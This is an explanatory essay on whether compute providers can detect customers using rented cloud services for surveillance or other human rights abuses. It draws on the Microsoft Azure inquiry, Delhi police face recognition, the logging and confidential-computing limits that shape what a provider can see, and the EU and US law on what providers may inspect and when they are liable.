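# Can a compute provider detect human rights abuse by the customers it leases to?

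## What would a provider have to detect?

Compute providers rent out processors, storage and the services that run on them. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose customers range from hobbyists to defence ministries. Smaller firms lease little besides GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Some customers use what they rent to spy on people or repress them. In 2025, for example, journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was keeping recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft switched off part of the service after an inquiry. Whether a provider could detect such use on its own depends on how much of the customer's system it runs and on what counts as detection, which is the harder question.

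### Ways of leasing compute

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), a short document from the US standards agency, is the source of the usual vocabulary. Under its definition, a cloud customer can obtain server time or storage automatically, without involving anyone at the provider. A provider may therefore have many customers whom none of its staff has ever spoken to, but it does meter what each of them consumes, at least for billing.

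Mell and Grance sort cloud services by how much of the software the customer controls. A customer of infrastructure services chooses the operating system and every program that runs on it. On a platform service, the provider runs the operating system and supplies tools, and the customer brings an application. With software services, the customer only uses a finished program, such as web-based email. Hosted AI models came later but fit the same scheme.

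| What the customer leases | What the provider runs | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bare machine (a whole physical computer) | Building, power, network, hardware | Everything on the machine, including the operating system |
| Virtual machine (a share of a physical computer that software makes behave like a separate one) | The same, plus the software that divides the computer among customers | Operating system, storage, programs, some network settings |
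| Managed service (a ready-made database, transcription or face-matching tool) | The same, plus the operating system and the tool | The data that goes in, the settings, the application around the tool |
| Hosted AI model | The same, plus the model | The instructions and documents sent to the model, and the use of its answers |

A police force that wants to match faces can run its own matching program on a bare-metal or virtual machine, in which case the provider supplies little more than a computer. It can also send photographs to a managed face-matching service, which compares them using a program the provider wrote. Managed services also make surveillance tools much easier to build. LEO Technologies, a small Californian company, built a system called Verus from Amazon's ready-made tools, including its transcription service. American jails use Verus to transcribe inmates' phone calls and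 search them for keywords. By early 2022 the company was advertising more than 107 million transcribed conversations.

Government-only clouds can fall under any category in the table, because they are defined by who shares the machines. Mell and Grance use the term "community cloud" for infrastructure reserved for organisations with common concerns, such as a mission or security requirements. The provider, the customers or a third party may own and operate it, and it may be on the customers' own premises. The provider's control can therefore differ greatly between two government clouds that are marketed in the same way.

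The party doing the harm may also be a customer's customer. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude entered US military work through a platform belonging to the data-analysis firm Palantir. A compute provider at the start of such a chain may know only the company it bills.

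### Three things to detect

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) refer companies to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two international covenants that turned it into treaty law, and the core labour standards. In armed conflict they add humanitarian law, which protects civilians.

A provider would have to detect a handful of uses. One is mass interception, in which a state records a whole population's calls and looks for suspects afterwards, invading the privacy of everyone who was never a suspect. Another is face recognition that searches crowds for members of an ethnic minority. A government may also track dissidents by combining phone locations, messages and contacts to follow journalists or opponents, and an army may use software to draw up targeting lists that rank people or buildings for attack. One store of data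 can serve several of these purposes. According to IHRB, sources inside the Israeli unit said it had used the recorded calls to plan airstrikes and justify arrests.

A provider looking for human rights abuse could learn three things about a customer. It could learn that the customer is a risky actor, such as a security service with a record of torture or a front company for one. It could learn that the customer runs a system able to intercept, identify or follow people in bulk. Or it could learn that the system violates rights because it has processed real people's calls, faces or movements without a lawful basis, or on a scale that no legitimate aim could justify.

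Each of these can be true without the others. A notorious security service also uses computers for payroll and email. An airport and a secret police force can run the same face-matching software. Some of the worst uses need no special system. A list of people to arrest fits in a spreadsheet, which a provider would miss if it searched only for surveillance-capable systems.

### Missing children and protesters

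The difference between a system capable of surveillance and a human rights violation is easiest to see in Delhi, where one police force has used face matching for both of the purposes that people usually contrast.

In 2018 the Delhi High Court directed the use of face recognition to find missing children, and the police bought a system on that authority, as Tripathi and Jain recount in *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*. This type of software turns a photograph of a face into a digital map, compares it with every map in a database and returns a list of candidates with similarity scores, from which a human analyst picks. Identity Week's *Delhi police used facial recognition to track down 3000 missing children* reports that in a four-day trial police ran the system on about 45,000 children in the city, and it recognised 2,930 of them as missing. That figure needs some caution,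 because the police told the same court in 2018 that their technology was only 2% accurate, and *From Protests to Chai, Facial Recognition is Creeping up on us* (Marda, 2020) puts its accuracy below 1% in August 2019. Neither account explains what the percentage measures.

The use changed in December 2019, when crowds were protesting against a new citizenship law based on religion. The Star's *Police use face recognition software as India protests intensify* (2019) relays an Indian Express report that police had begun running footage of the protests through the software to pick out "habitual protesters". Access Now's *Activists rally against illegal surveillance of CAA protests* reproduces a report in which an anonymous senior officer confirmed that police had bought the software to trace missing children and had used it at the protests, but insisted that the force was "not violating privacy".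 Newspapers found the new use first, and in 2020 the police admitted a wider one in reply to a request under India's right-to-information law.

Suppose a compute provider had hosted the system in both periods. Each time, photographs would arrive, and a program would turn them into facial maps, compare the maps and return a ranked list. The volume might rise in the second period, but a bigger search for children would raise it too. The two periods differed in whose faces were in the database, where the photographs came from, what officers did with a match, and whether any legal authority covered the search. The provider would have to open customer content to check the first two, and information about the other two would not be on its machines.

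Even someone who knew all four would not have a settled answer. In the summer of 2026, Delhi police used facial recognition at a student protest at Jantar Mantar, the city's customary protest site. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that the police told India's Supreme Court they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records there between 20 and 26 July. They called the scanning legitimate and proportionate, and said the system did not create or keep profiles of everyone present. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, objects in *Smile, You're At A Protest* that the system could find those 2,873 people only by scanning everybody else too. BOOM adds that the police order of June 2022 covers missing children, unclaimed bodies and serious crime, and does not mention protests.

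The legal test is fairly clear, but applying it is harder. Marda explains that, since 2017, an intrusion on privacy in India must be necessary and proportionate, pursue a legitimate aim and have a rational connection to that aim. A member of parliament has petitioned the Supreme Court to declare indiscriminate scanning of peaceful assemblies unconstitutional. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports the claim that the police acted in a "complete legal vacuum". The petitioner's counsel also complained that private companies host the data. Jain's *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* (2026), written for the legal news site LiveLaw, reports that the court issued notice on a plea against the scanning on 3 November, and that one judge asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in a public place. The court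 has yet to rule.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act generally bars police from using live face recognition in public places but makes an exception for finding abducted people, so the same computation can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. Other jurisdictions may well have different rules.

I don't expect any provider to resolve, using only what it can see from inside a data centre, a question that a supreme court has not resolved with both parties in front of it.

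BOOM reports that in part of the 2026 scanning, matching ran on hardware inside a police van and on officers' own phones, so a compute provider would not have detected it.

### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles in June 2011. They create no new obligations in international law, but companies such as Microsoft say they follow them. They apply to firms of every size, including small GPU lessors, though a small lessor may use simpler procedures than Amazon.

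Under the Principles a company can be involved in harm in three ways, and Ruggie (2016), who wrote them, stresses that each brings a different responsibility. A company may cause harm through its own activities, as a provider would if it misused personal data it held. It may contribute to harm that someone else does, for example if its engineers tailored a system for bulk interception knowing what it was for. Or its products may be directly linked to harm through a business relationship without the company contributing to it, for example if a ministry kept intercepted calls in ordinary rented storage. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so, and one that is only linked to it should still try to prevent or reduce it.

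People disagree about where contribution to a harm begins. Ruggie later described a continuum, where a company's position depends on how far it enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how it responded. On that view, a provider that learns of an abuse and changes nothing moves towards contributing. This could tempt companies not to look, which is why the test includes what they should have known. It is much less clear how much a provider should know about data it has promised not to open.

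The Principles prescribe human rights due diligence as the way to find such harm. A company assesses the harm that its business does or might do, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked and reports on it. This has to continue throughout the relationship, because a customer's use can change, as it did in Delhi. A company with too many business partners to examine may start where the risk is greatest, judging by the client's circumstances or the type of service. The UN human rights office's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) applies this approach to what customers do with technology products.

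The Principles also tell companies to consult the people who may be affected. This is difficult for a compute provider because it usually has no relationship with those people, who may not know whose servers store their calls. Where direct consultation is impossible, the Principles suggest consulting credible independent experts, including human rights defenders.

### Ask, suspend or terminate

When a company is only linked to a harm, what it should do depends largely on its leverage, which the Principles define as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A company with leverage should use it, and one without should try to gain some, for instance by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that doing so might cause. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company should either see change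 or decide whether to end the relationship.

By that reasoning, the practical test of a detection method is whether it gives a compute provider enough reason to question a customer, suspend its service or end its lease.

A provider can ask a customer who uses a system, for what purpose and under what legal authority. Asking takes little effort and does no harm to an innocent customer, so a weak signal is enough to justify it. If a police force starts running face matching at scale, its provider has reason to ask, whether the police are looking for children or for protesters.

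Suspending means switching off particular services while the matter is open. This harms an innocent customer and may harm the public, since a search for missing children that relied on those services would also stop. The provider therefore needs specific evidence that ties this customer's use to something the acceptable use policy forbids, but it doesn't need legal proof of a violation. In the Azure case, Microsoft disabled specified services and gave the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use was within the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

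A provider that terminates a customer's lease loses most of its leverage and its view of what the customer does next. The customer may move its data to a competitor. Termination calls for either strong evidence of serious abuse or a customer that will not answer questions or change its behaviour. It also calls for a judgement about who would be worse off afterwards. A detection method that can only justify questioning the customer may still lead to termination if the customer refuses to say what the system is for.

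## What can a provider see without opening a customer's data?

Microsoft's Azure inquiry found enough to switch off services to the Israeli ministry without opening any of the ministry's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in September 2025 that the investigators had worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. Any provider builds up records like these about its customers, even those it doesn't suspect of anything.

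Providers publish how they distinguish such records from customer content. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines content in its *Data Privacy FAQs* as the software, text, audio, video and images that a customer or its users put on the service, and any results they compute from them. This excludes contact details and bills, as well as the names and tags that customers give to their storage and the permissions they set. If a police unit named a storage container "intercepted calls", AWS could read the name without opening the container. AWS advises customers to keep confidential information out of these labels, and a competent intelligence agency presumably follows that advice.

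### Accounts, orders and bills

Google Cloud collects the usernames, names, contact details and job titles that a customer supplies, and records the customer's charges and payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that they typically also collect tax identifiers, IP addresses, access times and sometimes government identity documents.

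Customers can fake much of what a provider sees without opening their data. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that US cloud providers had no duty at the time to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced AI chips. Even a customer's real name may not show who is using the chips, because a contract with a defence ministry won't necessarily reveal which unit logs in.

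The order is much harder to fake. A customer has to ask for the hardware it wants, and the provider records the type and number of processors and the hours of use in order to bill for them. Heim and colleagues rate these records as difficult or impossible for customers to alter. An order for a managed service is more informative than an order for virtual machines, because the service has a known function, such as transcription, translation or face matching. But a police force would order the same transcription service for its own interviews as for wiretaps.

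Google typically keeps payment records for at least five years, for tax and accounting reasons, and most other usage records for up to 180 days, though it may keep some longer to investigate fraud or a breach of its terms. A provider that learns of an abuse two years later can therefore probably still establish who paid and how much, but it may have deleted most of the technical detail.

### Region, storage and traffic

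A provider can see which region a customer has chosen for storing its content. AWS undertakes not to move content elsewhere without the customer's agreement, apart from a few exceptions such as a legal order, so the location usually reflects the customer's own decision. Microsoft's evidence included the Israeli ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. That is an unusual place for an Israeli military unit to keep its data, and a provider might reasonably ask why it was chosen. But customers also use foreign regions for backup or because they need capacity, so the location alone justifies little more than asking.

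A provider also can't tell from storage volume what kind of data a customer keeps. The technology news site The Decoder relays a report, based on leaked documents, that the Israeli military kept 11,500 terabytes on Azure in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit accused of storing phone calls. That is enough space for about 400 million hours of audio at 64 kilobits per second, the rate of an ordinary landline call, or for a year of footage from roughly 1,450 security cameras recording at 2 megabits per second. But because providers charge for storage by volume, the totals may survive in billing records long after the detailed logs are gone.

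Network traffic could narrow this down. The provider runs the network even when it leases a bare machine, so it can measure how much data enters and leaves, and it may see the addresses at each end. A constant stream from a phone company into a security service's storage would be about the best sign of mass interception available to a provider without opening content. The customer can hide the source by sending the recordings through one of its own offices first. Encryption hides the contents either way. Google's 180-day limit would normally apply to these technical records.

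### Management logs and telemetry

Cloud services also log what customers do to their own set-up. According to AWS's documentation, *Working with CloudTrail event history*, AWS by default records management events, such as creating a storage container, managing user identities or changing the rules that route traffic. Customers can look back over 90 days of these events, one region at a time. Microsoft keeps Azure's activity log for 90 days, and customers cannot edit or delete the entries. The free version of its identity service stores only seven days of activity data. These limits apply to what customers can see, and a provider may keep its own records longer.

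From such a log, a provider could learn that a ministry created a storage container in March and gave forty analysts permission to read it, but not which recordings the analysts played. AWS's default event history excludes operations on stored data, and Azure's activity log doesn't usually record reads. A customer can switch on more detailed logs, but one with something to hide has no reason to. This is a serious gap because most of the harm in a surveillance system begins when someone reads the data.

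Providers collect telemetry from their hardware, such as power draw, temperature and network load, to keep their machines working. Some also measure how busy each chip is and how fast data moves through its memory. Azure collects basic metrics by default, according to *What is logged in Azure and how long are the logs retained?*, a University of Illinois guide for its own users. Collecting readings from inside a bare machine is harder, because the customer controls all the software on it. Google counts performance metrics among its usage records, so the 180-day limit would usually apply to them.

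A provider can tell from telemetry how hard a machine is working and how its load changes over time, but not what the work is for, and sometimes not even what kind of work it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

### Support tickets and the provider's engineers

Customers often explain what a system is supposed to do when they ask for help fixing it. Google Cloud keeps records of these exchanges, which can include recordings of support calls. It may also pass ticket details to outside contractors, so the person who hears a revealing remark may not work for Google. What the provider learns also depends on what the customer chooses to disclose, and an agency with good engineers may rarely need to file a ticket.

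The provider's engineers can learn much more, usually by talking to the customer. AWS bars its staff from remotely accessing customer data except to help a customer who asks, to prevent fraud and abuse, or to comply with the law. But engineers who help to design a system have to know roughly what it is for. Microsoft sold the Israeli ministry professional services as well as cloud services. Microsoft (2025) reports that it also gave the Israeli government emergency help with rescuing hostages in the weeks after 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others. Somebody at the company must have known enough about those requests to decide which to approve.

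What engineers know about a customer lasts only as long as they stay and their emails survive, and it may not reach their managers. Some engineers hold security clearances from foreign governments, which may forbid them to tell their own employer what they have seen. After its inquiry, Microsoft said it would review how it manages such clearances. It has also opened a channel for employees to raise concerns about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wish. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, count the clearance changes among the main results of the inquiry.

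A company can also question its engineers and still miss the problem. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees for its first review, published in May 2025, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. Four months later, with specific newspaper allegations to check, it found supporting evidence in its business records.

### Working out the type and amount of computing

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can combine these records to work out what type of AI work a customer is running and how much computing it takes, mostly from information it already has.

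The amount is simple arithmetic. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives their formula:

Operations = peak operations per second of one chip × share of that peak in use × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer that runs 1,000 chips for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed of 10^15 operations per second uses about 10^24 operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour, as Egan and Heim note, so they already know every number in this calculation except perhaps the utilisation. If they don't know the utilisation, they can assume 100% and get an upper limit. The total also limits the size of any single job the customer could have run.

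A provider can start with the order to guess what type of workload a customer is running. In 2024, a customer that wanted tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network was much more likely than others to be training a large model. Telemetry can then support or weaken that guess. During training, the chips run at a fairly constant rate, the servers exchange data in regular patterns, and little data passes to or from the internet. Inference tends to be more variable. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often collect this data already. Classifiers built on similar data have reached about 95% accuracy in research settings, but that accuracy may not carry over to a commercial data centre.

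The paper is about companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It doesn't cover police forces or armies, and two of its assumptions fit those customers badly.

One assumption concerns scale. Heim and colleagues would examine only the very largest workloads, which makes the job manageable. But surveillance can need much less computing power. The face matching that Delhi police ran in a van would fall far below any threshold designed for AI developers if it ran in a data centre. The other assumption concerns the cost of hiding. A customer can disguise its work by running it inefficiently, and the paper suggests that this may be too expensive when a single training run costs tens of millions of dollars. For a ministry running a modest transcription job, wasting a third of its chips would add little cost.

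A customer can also split its work between accounts or providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that many apparently separate customers may be one actor, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that catching this would probably require providers to share information. Even in the field researchers designed these methods for, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that misuse, such as using AI to find weaknesses in other people's software, would need enough inference to stand out.

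"Type" here also refers only to a broad category, such as training or inference. The searches for missing children and for protesters were both inference, so a provider could not tell them apart by type. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider cannot check which model a customer is running, or on what data, without looking at the customer's code and data.

### Customer-held keys and confidential computing

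A provider may be unable to read a customer's data even if it decides to, because customers can encrypt what they store so that no one can read it without the key. AWS lets customers either leave the keys to AWS or keep complete control of them. If only the customer can use the key, the provider can still see how much the customer stores and where, but it can't read the files.

This protects data in storage. To search or transcribe a recording, however, a computer has to decrypt it into memory, and on an ordinary virtual machine the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and could in principle read that memory. Confidential computing closes the gap. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

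1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and publishes certificates that let anyone check the processor's signatures.
2. The customer starts a protected virtual machine. The processor creates a separate memory key, which never leaves the chip, and uses it to encrypt whatever the machine writes to memory.
3. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software that has loaded and signs it.
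4. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and checks that the fingerprint matches the software it meant to run. Engineers call this attestation.
5. If both checks succeed, the customer sends the key for its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.
6. The processor decrypts the data only while working on it. An administrator who copied the memory would get scrambled bytes.

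The provider still knows how many machines the customer uses, for how long, in which region and with how much traffic. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some versions of the protection, but a provider that did this would be defeating security it had sold to the customer.

Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more development, customers could use the same signatures to prove facts about a workload to a provider without revealing the rest of it. This would help the provider only if the customer agreed to provide the proof.

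### Other servers, isolated clouds and resellers

Some of a customer's computing does not run on the provider's machines. Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that its reviews of the Israeli ministry did not cover this use. It also could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Google and Amazon won the Israeli government's main cloud contract, Project Nimbus, and Google has only a limited view of what happens under it.

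A government may also want a cloud with no connection to outside networks. Google sells an "air-gapped" version of its cloud for this purpose. Such a system cannot send usage records back to the provider, so the provider knows only what it installed and what the customer or visiting engineers report.

A more ordinary obstacle is that some customers buy cloud services through a reseller, which sets up the account, sends the bill and answers questions. Google Cloud lets authorised resellers view a customer's account and billing information, and some can suspend the account. Google still holds usage records for the end customer, but the reseller may know the customer far better.

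The provider sees less when the intermediary builds its own product on rented services, as LEO Technologies did with its jail-call system. If LEO put every jail through a single account, Amazon would see one California company with a large transcription bill and could not tell from the total which jail had sent which calls.

The table shows what a provider can normally see under each type of lease. When customers hold their own encryption keys or use confidential computing, the provider can still see most of these records, but it may be unable to read the content even if it has permission.

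| What the customer leases | What the provider can see without opening content | What it cannot see | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare machine | Account, bill, region, hours, power draw, traffic on the provider's network | Operating system, programs, most readings from inside the machine | Heim and colleagues; Google Cloud |
| Virtual machine | The same, plus settings, permissions, changes to the set-up and often how busy the chips are | Programs, files, what users read | AWS; Microsoft; Heim and colleagues |
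| Managed service | The same kinds of record, plus which tool the customer uses and how much | Whose calls or faces go in, and why | AWS; Smith |
| Hosted AI model | Which model the customer uses and how much, plus its prompts if the provider logs them | What the customer does with the answers | Smith; Google Cloud |
| Software or an isolated cloud on the customer's premises | What it sold, and what the customer or visiting engineers report | Nearly all use | Microsoft |
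| Any service through a reseller | The reseller's bill, and the end customer's account if it has its own | Possibly who the end customer is | Google Cloud |

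## What is a provider allowed to inspect, and what must it find out?

A provider may use most of the records it holds about a customer. The law is stricter about customer content, though it often restricts disclosing that content more than inspecting it. Providers have almost no duty to find out what their customers are doing.

### Opening content and using records

The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It makes breaking into stored messages a crime but exempts access that the service provider authorises, so the Act would not stop Amazon from reading its customers' files. But a provider that serves the public may not knowingly disclose stored content to anyone unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent, a warrant, or an emergency in which a US agency needs the information to save a life. If Microsoft had opened the Israeli ministry's storage and found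 recorded phone calls, it could not simply have given them to a newspaper.

The Act is much looser about usage records. A provider may give them to anyone except US federal, state and local authorities, which need legal process or an exception. A provider could therefore show bills and access logs to an outside auditor without breaching the Act.

Providers have set tighter limits for themselves. Amazon, for example, restricts staff access. Lu (2025) notes in *Compute Monitoring* that Microsoft also denies its staff access by default, while Google is vaguer, saying it may process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

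European law also restricts inspection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. A cloud company is normally the processor of its customers' content, and under Article 28 it may process personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. Listening to recordings to check for abuse is also processing, so a provider that did this for its own purposes would become a controller for that work and would need its own legal ground. A customer can agree to such checks in advance, but a secretive one has little reason to. If a provider believes an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the customer, but Article 28 does not require it to tell a regulator or the people whose data it holds.

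Providers are generally the data controllers of their own billing and security records. They can examine these records for signs of abuse if they have a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in enforcing their terms.

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts, including cloud storage companies, to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. The Act doesn't stop a host from looking voluntarily, and under Article 7 a host that does so diligently and in good faith doesn't lose its protection from liability just for looking. A host must tell the authorities if it comes across information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. But the Act covers services offered to customers in the EU, so it may well not apply when an Israeli ministry rents Dutch servers.

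State secrecy laws mostly affect the provider's staff. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, a government contractor commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure about defence without lawful authority. The contractor has that authority only if an official grants it or if the disclosure serves the contracted work and breaks no official restriction. An engineer who told the company's human rights team about a suspicious system might meet neither condition. In the United States, classified information may go only to people with a security clearance who need it for their work, which would usually rule out the same team. A provider can generally still study its ordinary bills and logs under these laws, unless the government has classified those too.

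### The EU directive covers suppliers, not customers

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024) made part of the UN Guiding Principles binding, and an amendment of February 2026 narrowed it. According to LexBlog, a legal news site, it now applies to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, though foreign companies are assessed on their EU turnover. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are large enough to be covered, but a small GPU lessor is not. Eubelius' *Omnibus I Package* (2026) gives July 2028 as the deadline for writing the due diligence rules into national law, and companies must comply a year later.

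A company covered by the directive must look for harm in its own operations, its subsidiaries and its business partners. But as the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) explains, partners count only if they are related to the company's "chain of activities". The directive defines this chain to include firms that help produce the company's goods or services, but on the sales side it includes only firms that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. A ministry that rents storage from the company does none of these things, so it is outside the chain. Microsoft would have to consider the people who mine minerals for its servers, but not the people whose calls a customer stores on them.

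A lawyer could argue that harm done with the servers counts because running them is one of the provider's own operations. I doubt a court would accept such a surprising way around a definition that leaves customers out.

The amended directive requires companies to find out less even about their suppliers. According to the law firm Noerr, a company can concentrate on the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, and a scoping exercise replaces a full map of the supply chain. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* adds that companies should work from reasonably available information. The amendment also dropped the common EU rule on civil liability, so victims must rely on national law. The environmental law group ClientEarth objects that the EU presented these changes as mere simplification.

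Under the Guiding Principles, companies should consider what their customers do, but the principles are not binding. Export licensing can also involve checks on the end user of the goods it covers.

### Cisco v. Doe

Lawsuits in US federal courts were another source of pressure on technology companies until June 2026, when the Supreme Court largely removed that pressure in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026).

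No court has tested the facts, because the case never got past Cisco's motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs are thirteen Chinese nationals and one US citizen who all practise Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party banned in 1999. According to their complaint, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarises in her dissent, the party wanted a nationwide system called the Golden Shield to find Falun Gong members online. They allege that Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it, so the party invited American companies to submit designs and chose Cisco, a maker of network equipment, in 2001.

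The plaintiffs allege that Cisco's marketing in China promoted its products as useful for the "douzheng" of Falun Gong, the Communist Party's term for its violent campaign against the group. They also allege that engineers in the United States built tools that identified believers by their patterns of internet use, and that Chinese officials used the information in torture sessions, for example to threaten a prisoner's family. If all this is true, Cisco didn't need to detect the abuse, because it had built the system for the campaign.

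The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court had left room for judges to recognise new kinds of claim under it, provided they were cautious. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that judges may no longer do so. She reasoned that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress and that these cases inevitably affect foreign policy. Since judges can't create a right to sue over the violations themselves, they can't create one against companies that helped.

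The US citizen also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The court held that this does not include people who only aid the torturer. The court split 6-3 on the older statute, but only Sotomayor disagreed with the result under the 1991 Act (White & Case, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, 2026).

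Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it. She argued that judges could weigh foreign policy case by case. She considered this case an easy one because the US government had repeatedly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong and China had not objected to the suit. She also argued that a company that equips a torture chamber does subject the victims to torture. The majority answered that Congress, the president or international bodies could provide a remedy.

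Few of these suits had succeeded anyway. A study Sotomayor cites counted 300 under the older statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. But a suit that survived the early stages could push a company into a large settlement. *Cisco Slams The Door on ATS, and Perhaps All Other, Implied Causes* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, welcomes the end of that pressure. Such a suit could also force a company to hand over internal documents, so the ruling removes one way for outsiders to learn what a provider knew.

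Some liability remains. The older statute still allows claims over piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, none of which is likely to involve a cloud company. A person who tortures or orders torture can still be sued under the 1991 Act. But according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), nearly all the suits against companies under the older statute alleged aiding and abetting. US prosecutors can still charge people who help commit federal crimes, including torture abroad. Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, expects more claims in state and foreign courts. He is a former US ambassador for war crimes issues and supported the plaintiffs in a brief to the court.

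### What a provider has to know

A provider can help with an abuse without intending it, so its liability often depends on what it knew. The standards vary:

| Where the standard applies | Who can be responsible | What they must have known or intended |
|---|---|---|
| UN war crimes tribunals, such as the one for the former Yugoslavia | Individuals | They knew their help would assist a crime, even if they didn't want the crime to happen |
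| International Criminal Court | Individuals | They helped in order to make the crime easier, or they deliberately contributed to a group's crime knowing what the group intended |
| French criminal law on crimes against humanity | Individuals and companies | They knew that others were committing such crimes, or were about to, and that their help made this easier |
| US civil suits over terrorism | Individuals and companies | They consciously and culpably took part, so as to help the wrongful act succeed |
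| UN Guiding Principles (not law) | Companies | They knew or should have known |

The French rule comes from a 2021 decision about Lafarge, a cement company accused of paying the Islamic State group to keep its Syrian plant running. France's highest criminal court held that a company could be complicit in crimes against humanity without sharing the perpetrators' aims. A provider that kept hosting a system after learning that it was used in such crimes would face more legal risk under that rule than at the International Criminal Court, which tries only individuals and usually requires that they acted in order to assist the crime.

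The US terrorism standard comes from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little about it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, and failing to remove it did not amount to taking part in the attack. A provider of ordinary rented storage could make much the same defence more easily than one whose engineers had tailored a system for the customer.

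In the Falun Gong case, Cisco asked the Supreme Court to decide whether knowledge is enough in suits under the 1789 statute, or whether plaintiffs must show a purpose to assist. The court left that question out when it agreed to hear the case (order in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, 2026).

### The data protection complaints over Azure

Campaigners have also turned to data protection law, under which a regulator need not prove that a company knew of a crime. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that negligence is enough for a fine under the GDPR.

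In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Microsoft because its European headquarters are there. The council supplied internal Microsoft files and claimed to act for Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and for people in the EU who often communicate with them, the Irish Times (2025) reports. It alleged that Microsoft's processing enabled the Israeli military to intercept and store Palestinians' calls on a mass scale, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*. Employees also alleged that Microsoft had helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Microsoft disputed the council's claims about the effectiveness of its inquiries. AFP's *Microsoft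 faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reported that the regulator was assessing the complaint, and the regulator does not seem to have announced a decision since.

A second complaint followed in the Netherlands in December 2026, from the campaign groups Ekō and The Rights Forum. It concerns Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the groups rely on a whistleblower's records, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed. They say technical logs show that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle monitoring, security and authentication for the app. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that the groups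 want the regulator to investigate and take enforcement action, and that fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If the logs are genuine, Microsoft already held the evidence, and outsiders learned of it only because an employee leaked it.

The GDPR binds a processor based in the EU even when its customer is elsewhere, but it probably doesn't bind an Israeli ministry just because the ministry uses that processor. In both complaints, the campaigners therefore have to show that Microsoft broke its own duties. A processor that only followed instructions has a fairly good defence, although European regulators' joint guidance warns against letting the EU become a "data haven" for processing that would be unacceptable there. The campaigners' case would be stronger if they could show that Microsoft helped decide what the system was for.

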